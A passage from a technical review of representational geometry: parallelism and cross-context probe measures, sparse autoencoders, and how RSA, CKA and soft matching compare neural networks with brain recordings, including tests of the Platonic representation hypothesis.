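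Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to find out which part of the method fails. In artificial data with known features, autoencoders did poorly on new combinations of familiar features. Replacing the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input did not solve this, but recovery was nearly perfect when that algorithm was given the true dictionary. The main problem was therefore that the autoencoders had learned wrong directions. This is encouraging for the three-step proposal in principle, but learning the dictionary remains unsolved. On real activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B, searching for a code for each input with a learned dictionary beat a common type of autoencoder on all eight data sets.

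### Removing a nonlinearity

Changing the activity that probes read can sometimes improve them. Yang and colleagues proved that certain activation functions weaken abstraction, which suggests that removing the activation function just before the probed layer should make coding directions more parallel. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that has 35 blocks of layers and uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They replaced the GELU in the final block with a linear version and left everything else unchanged.

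They used 18 concepts, each a change of language such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs such as "dog" and "perro". The context here is the word's meaning, so PS is the average cosine between the arrows for different word pairs. To measure transfer, they trained a probe to tell the two languages apart on 40 pairs and tested it on the other 40.

| | With GELU | Without GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Average PS | 0.207 | 0.242 |
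| Average probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy for French–Spanish | 85.0% | 83.8% |

PS rose for all 18 concepts, and probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17. Accuracy fell for French–Spanish, but only by one word out of the 80 in the test. The average improvement was also less than one word per concept. Fifteen of the concepts involve English, so the 18 results aren't independent.

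The probes were accurate even though PS was only about 0.2, partly because they learned from many pairs. Averaging many arrows cancels much of what is specific to each word. If the cosine between any two arrows is 0.207, the average of 40 arrows has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new one. Removing the GELU raises that cosine only to about 0.47, so a large gain in accuracy was unlikely.

Yang and colleagues did the same with the vision network DINOv3, using pictures of cubes and spheres and removing the GELU in one block at a time. PS for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 blocks.

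The results agree with the theory's prediction, but the theorem covers S-shaped functions and ReLUs, not GELU. Removing the GELU also changes the size and content of what the block adds to the activity. A useful control would be to remove the block's contribution altogether. If PS rose just as much, the improvement wouldn't depend on making the block linear.

### Checking a claimed feature

PS and CCGP can test whether a proposed feature direction represents the same thing in different contexts. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in a language model represents deception. The researcher would collect pairs of texts that differ only in whether a speaker is lying, in contexts such as business emails, fiction and French dialogue. Each context gives an arrow from honest to deceptive texts. CCGP is the accuracy of a probe trained on some contexts and tested on the others. If the claimed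 direction comes from an autoencoder, its cosine with each arrow shows whether it matches the general concept or only deception in one context, such as emails.

The two measures are most informative together, and alongside ordinary accuracy within each context.

| Accuracy within contexts | PS | CCGP | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | One direction works in all the tested contexts |
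| High | High | Low | Other features shift the activity past the probe's threshold |
| High | Low | High | The shared part of the arrows is small but larger than the noise |
| High | Low | Low | The direction depends on the context |
| Low | Any | Low | The feature is absent, or a linear probe can't recover it |

If PS is high but CCGP is low, adjusting the threshold in each new context may fix the probe. If both are low, the researcher needs a separate probe for each context or a nonlinear method. For a feature such as "red square", the researcher can also check whether a linear readout can solve XOR. If it can't, and PS for colour and shape is close to 1, the combined feature probably comes from the autoencoder's penalty.

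A regular code can have a low PS. According to Goodfire, language models arrange the months of the year in a loop. If the months were evenly spaced on a circle, the arrow from January to February would point opposite to the arrow from July to August. The average cosine between the 12 arrows for "one month later" would be −0.09, even though the code is regular. PS is a test for straight directions, so when a variable has more than two values, it should be used with a plot of the average activity.

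Both measures also need the controls described earlier, such as correcting PS for noise and comparing CCGP with randomly arranged data. Even with these controls, a high score shows only that a probe can read the feature, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher could take the arrow from one context, add it to the activity in another, and see whether the output changes as expected from the label. For example, adding a deception arrow computed from emails should make a character in a story more likely to lie.

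## Does shared geometry mean that a network and a brain are aligned?

PS and CCGP describe one system at a time, so similar scores in a network and a brain area don't show how activity in one corresponds to activity in the other. To measure that correspondence, researchers give both systems the same inputs and compare their responses. They call the correspondence representational alignment, which is unrelated to whether an AI system's goals match those of its users. The measured alignment depends heavily on which differences between the responses the measure ignores.

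### Ways to compare two systems

The most common method uses linear regression to predict each neuron's activity from the network's units, then tests the predictions on held-out inputs. The regression can rotate and stretch the network's activity and give some directions no weight. It therefore ignores how strongly the network represents each variable, and it doesn't penalize the network for representing things that the neurons don't.

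Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, separately in each system, and then correlates the two lists of distances. Stretching the activity in one direction changes these distances, but rotating it doesn't, so RSA doesn't depend on what single neurons respond to. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is similar, but uses dot products instead of distances. It first subtracts each unit's average activity, then takes the cosine between the two systems' tables of dot products.

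One-to-one matching pairs every neuron with a unit so that the responses within pairs are as similar as possible. It ignores only the order of the neurons, but it requires equal numbers of neurons and units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this limit by allowing split matches. Each of the N neurons in one system has a share of 1/N to distribute among the M units in the other, and each unit must receive 1/M in total. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from neuron i to unit j, and xᵢ and yⱼ are their responses to all the inputs, the soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible value of

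Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Matching each neuron to the most similar unit is simpler than soft matching, but it favours large networks. Suppose two small networks of equal size have unrelated units, and a large network contains all the units of both. The simpler method gives each small network a perfect match with the large one. A version of soft matching based on correlations gives 50%, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small network being compared.

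### Equal parallelism, different distances

Suppose system A responds to the four coloured shapes with activity 3s·e₁ + c·e₂, where s and c are shape and colour as before, and e₁ and e₂ are now the axes of two neurons. A codes shape with strength 3 and colour with strength 1. System B swaps these strengths, with activity s·e₁ + 3c·e₂. System C is A rotated by 45 degrees, so both its neurons mix shape and colour. System D has one neuron, which codes shape with strength 3 and ignores colour.

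| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that A explains in the other, by regression | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance that the other explains in A, by regression | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| RSA, using squared distances | −0.32 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Soft matching, using correlations | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

Two systems can have equal PS without being similar under RSA. PS is 1 for both variables in A, B and C, and A and B can each be predicted perfectly from the other. But in A, the squared distance is 36 between two stimuli that differ only in shape, 4 between two that differ only in colour, and 40 between two that differ in both. In B, the values for shape and colour are swapped, so the correlation between the squared distances in A and those in B is −0.32.

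PS doesn't measure shared content either. A system that represented size and texture could have a PS of 1 for each and share no information with A. As A and D show, RSA isn't a safe measure because the variable with the largest effect on activity dominates the distances. *Representation biases* (2025) warns more generally that two systems can have high representational alignment even if they agree on only some features.

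The choice of measure affects real comparisons too. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with fMRI recordings from three high-level visual pathways. Regression ranked the pathways similarly for every network and hardly distinguished the networks from one another. Under soft matching, all four networks fitted the ventral stream best, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did. Neuroscientists associate the ventral stream with object recognition, so they expected the networks to fit it best. The match with their expectation is some reason to trust soft matching, the stricter measure, although it is risky to choose a measure because it gives the expected result.

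Flexible fitting can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgments and refitted all 20 models to those judgments. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data.

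Regression is a stricter test when run in both directions, because neurons can't predict parts of a network that have no counterpart in the brain. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the similar aim of identifying which parts of a network match brain activity.

### Superposition can hide shared features

A and B score differently on these measures with only two variables. With many features in superposition (along overlapping directions, because there are more features than units), the problem is worse. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write a system's activity as y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and each column of A is one feature's direction. They prove that with many inputs, and features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, both RSA and linear CKA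 approach

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) × Tr(G₂²))

Here G = AᵀA is a system's table of dot products between feature directions, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The score depends on how each system arranges the features, even when both have exactly the same ones. For systems A and B above, the tables have 9 and 1, and 1 and 9, on their diagonals, which gives 18/82, or 0.22. (Liu and colleagues' version of RSA correlates dot products, so it agrees with CKA here and not with the −0.32 from distances.)

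For another example, the earlier network spaced dogs, bridges and French text 120 degrees apart. A second network could instead put dogs and bridges at opposite ends of one line and French text at right angles to it. With a ReLU, both networks can correctly recover any feature that appears alone, but the formula gives them a similarity of only 0.84.

If two systems represent features along independent random directions, their expected similarity score is roughly m/(m + n), where m is the number of units and n the number of features. Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which 8 are present at a time. The theory of compressed sensing, which concerns the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that on the order of 40 units could be enough to recover them all. Two such systems would score about 0.04, even though the same features could be recovered from both. In simulations,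 Liu and colleagues also found pairs that shared only some of their features but scored higher than pairs with identical features and fewer units.

They then tested whether sparse autoencoders could reveal the hidden similarity. In artificial data, similarity between the recovered features and the other system's activity stayed near its maximum as long as there were enough units. Autoencoders without access to the true features did nearly as well. They also tested real networks, using 50,000 photographs to compare 630 pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, the sparse code of one layer predicted the other layer's activity better than the first layer's raw activity did.

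This agrees with the theory, but something other than superposition could also explain it. Liu and colleagues trained each layer's encoder partly to reconstruct the activity of the other layer in its pair, so the two autoencoders were not independent. The sparse code also had twice as many dimensions as the raw activity and came from a nonlinear transformation. An encoder like this might predict better even without superposition. Training an equally large nonlinear encoder without the sparsity requirement would test this.

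Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to brain recordings. That depends on how well sparse superposition describes neural activity and how good an autoencoder can be trained on the available data. They also acknowledge that directions may not be independent across brains, since some kinds of visual neurons recur across individuals and species. A low score between a network and a brain could therefore reflect either different features or different arrangements of the same features.

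### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Superposition can make similarity scores too low, but other problems make them too high. These problems matter for the Platonic representation hypothesis, an influential claim that Minyoung Huh and colleagues made in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) explains that the idea is appealing because a dense enough sample of reality may be compatible with only one geometry. Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are another example of this convergence.

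Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. One is width, because linear CKA between two unrelated sets of random activity grows with the number of units. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.5. The other is depth, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers from two networks, and deeper networks have more pairs and so a greater chance of a high score.

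Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling how inputs were paired between the two networks. They counted a score as zero unless it was higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. When the original score was the best across many layers, they also took the best score across those layers after each shuffle. With these corrections, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Networks trained on images and on text still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly argues that relations between inputs converge more than distances do.

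Liu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models may look more alike because they compress their features less, which would make existing similarities easier to see. They also suggest that superposition may distort large distances more than local neighbourhoods, which would fit Gröger and colleagues' result.

Shared neighbourhoods don't imply shared abstraction, because two networks can have the same nearest neighbour for every stimulus while only one of them represents colour abstractly. In system A, the stimulus nearest to the red square is the blue square. Adding an interaction part of strength 1, as in the earlier tetrahedron, makes the two colour arrows perpendicular and lowers PS for colour from 1 to 0, but every stimulus keeps the same nearest neighbour.

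### A test on human brains

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) tests a strong form of the hypothesis on fMRI recordings from eight people. If everyone's activity has the same shape, it should be possible to rotate one person's activity to match another's without knowing which responses belong to the same image.

Each person saw up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each, and most of these were shown to nobody else. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues first trained a separate encoder for each person to find patterns that recurred when the same image appeared again. To align two people's patterns, they grouped each person's patterns into clusters, matched the clusters by their distances from one another, and refined the resulting rotation step by step. They tested the rotation on 515 photographs that everyone had seen, by rotating each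 of the first person's patterns and finding the second person's closest pattern.

| Comparison | Correct image ranked first | Average rank of correct image |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.2% | 258 |
| Person to person, separate rotation for each pair | 78% | 2.7 |
| Person to person, one shared space | 82% | 2.1 |
| Network to person, best rotation | 29% | 13.3 |
| Network to person, best regression | 51% | 5.9 |

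The results between people are impressive because the method found the rotations without paired images. But all eight people have human brains and presumably broadly similar visual experience, so their common geometry doesn't show that networks share it. The comparison between networks and people did use paired images, and the results were still worse. For the vision network DINOv2, switching from a rotation to regression improved the average rank from 22.7 to 5.9. We would expect this if the network contained much of the relevant information but gave its features different strengths, as in A and B.

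Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used the same encoder design and training objective for every participant, which they note may have contributed to the match. They also note that finding the right image doesn't establish that distances are the same. When they compared repeated presentations within one participant, the correct image ranked first 99% of the time, but the correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.60.

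### Similar structure without a similar mechanism

If networks and brains converge, it may be only because both have learned the structure of natural images and language. Any sufficiently capable learner might do the same, whatever its mechanism. This explanation is close to the Platonic hypothesis, which attributes convergence to the world rather than to the learner.

Results from vision support this explanation. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these are the ones most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. However, a measure like RSA may not be very sensitive to the remaining dimensions, just as D looked almost identical to A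 even though D contained no information about colour.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* instead used regression to predict activity in macaque IT from 162 models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.74.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) tested the suggestion that language models resemble the brain because both learn by predicting what comes next. It compared the layers within each of six language models. The last layer was always the best at predicting the next word, but the best layers for predicting brain activity were 40% to 70% of the way through. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted fMRI responses better, with a correlation of 0.88. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions of the possibly curved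 surface on which a layer's activity lies. Training models to predict brain activity increased both their intrinsic dimension and the information they contained about meaning.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models and brains match because both build rich representations of meaning. They use "abstraction" to mean features that go beyond the surface of the text, not parallel coding directions. The comparison between layers doesn't rule out a role for prediction, because training to predict the next word may cause the middle layers to develop these features.

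### Do single units match too?

RSA and CKA can't detect whether single units in two systems respond to the same things. To test this, researchers rotate one system's responses at random, which preserves the distances between them, and check whether its units then match the other system's less well. Khosla and Williams found that in networks trained to recognize objects, the match declined steadily with rotation, even between networks with different architectures or training images. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports shared axes between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

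*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. It matched each unit or fMRI voxel in the target system to the model unit whose responses correlated best with its own, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences.

| Target | Model's own axes | Random rotation |
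|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Voxels in human language areas, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Voxels in human language areas, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small, but all 12 models matched the voxels better before rotation in both experiments. The matching method favours large networks, but this doesn't affect the comparison because rotation doesn't change a network's size. Models' own axes also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random axes did. But the best possible rotation matched much better than the models' own axes on every target except the brain, where the gap was smaller. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

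These axes belong to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. *Contravariance Theory* predicts matching units where an activation function acts on each unit separately, but no activation function does this in the residual stream. The advantage of the models' own axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

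Single units may therefore deserve more attention than they get under measures that ignore rotation. In vision, the evidence includes the partial match that Higgins and colleagues found between latent units and face neurons. The brain evidence for language is weaker because it comes from fMRI, which can't isolate single neurons. Meenakshi Khosla co-wrote all three papers that used the rotation test, so replication by other groups would be valuable.

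### Evidence beyond resemblance

Errors can distinguish systems whose arrows are equally parallel. With noise of standard deviation 1, system A misjudges colour on 16% of presentations but almost never misjudges shape, while system B misjudges shape on 16% but almost never misjudges colour. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei propose comparing the decision strategies of two observers, whether models or brains. For errors to be good evidence of alignment, the same images should repeatedly mislead both systems, and the reasons should be more specific than blur or poor lighting, which would make an image hard for almost any observer.

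Researchers can also test models under new conditions, especially ones chosen because competing models make different predictions about them. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers then used the models to create images that should drive neurons to specific firing rates, and differences between the models appeared when monkeys viewed the images. For language, a test can use sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study in which language models organized such meanings quite differently from people.

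Researchers can also test whether a change in the input affects two systems in corresponding ways, which comes closer to comparing coding directions. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) did this for several properties of objects, with data from five subjects. For the change from inanimate to animate, the mismatch between networks and brains was 0.39 times what shuffled data would give. The ratio was over 0.7 for two other properties, whether an object can be held and whether it is made of metal. A single similarity score would hide this difference between properties.

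The most informative experiments would intervene on the geometry. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) steered networks' geometry during training, which made the networks easier to predict from neurons and reduced their effective dimensionality. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, found that removing a small set of autoencoder features from models of video, audio and text weakened the models' predictions of brain activity. Both studies changed only the networks, and measured the match with brain activity rather than whether the two systems use their geometry in the same way. Zeng and Wang changed how language models behaved by training them for parallel arrows, but made no corresponding change in a brain.

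Researchers could run the direct test described earlier for the hidden-rule task in both a network and an animal's brain, by turning one image's context arrow away from the others. If parallel arrows have the same role in both, each system should make mistakes on that image but not on the others. As a control, researchers would rotate all the arrows together, which leaves PS unchanged. This could still disrupt behaviour at first, because the downstream neurons have learned to read the old direction, but a readout that relearned the new direction from a few images should again generalize to the rest.
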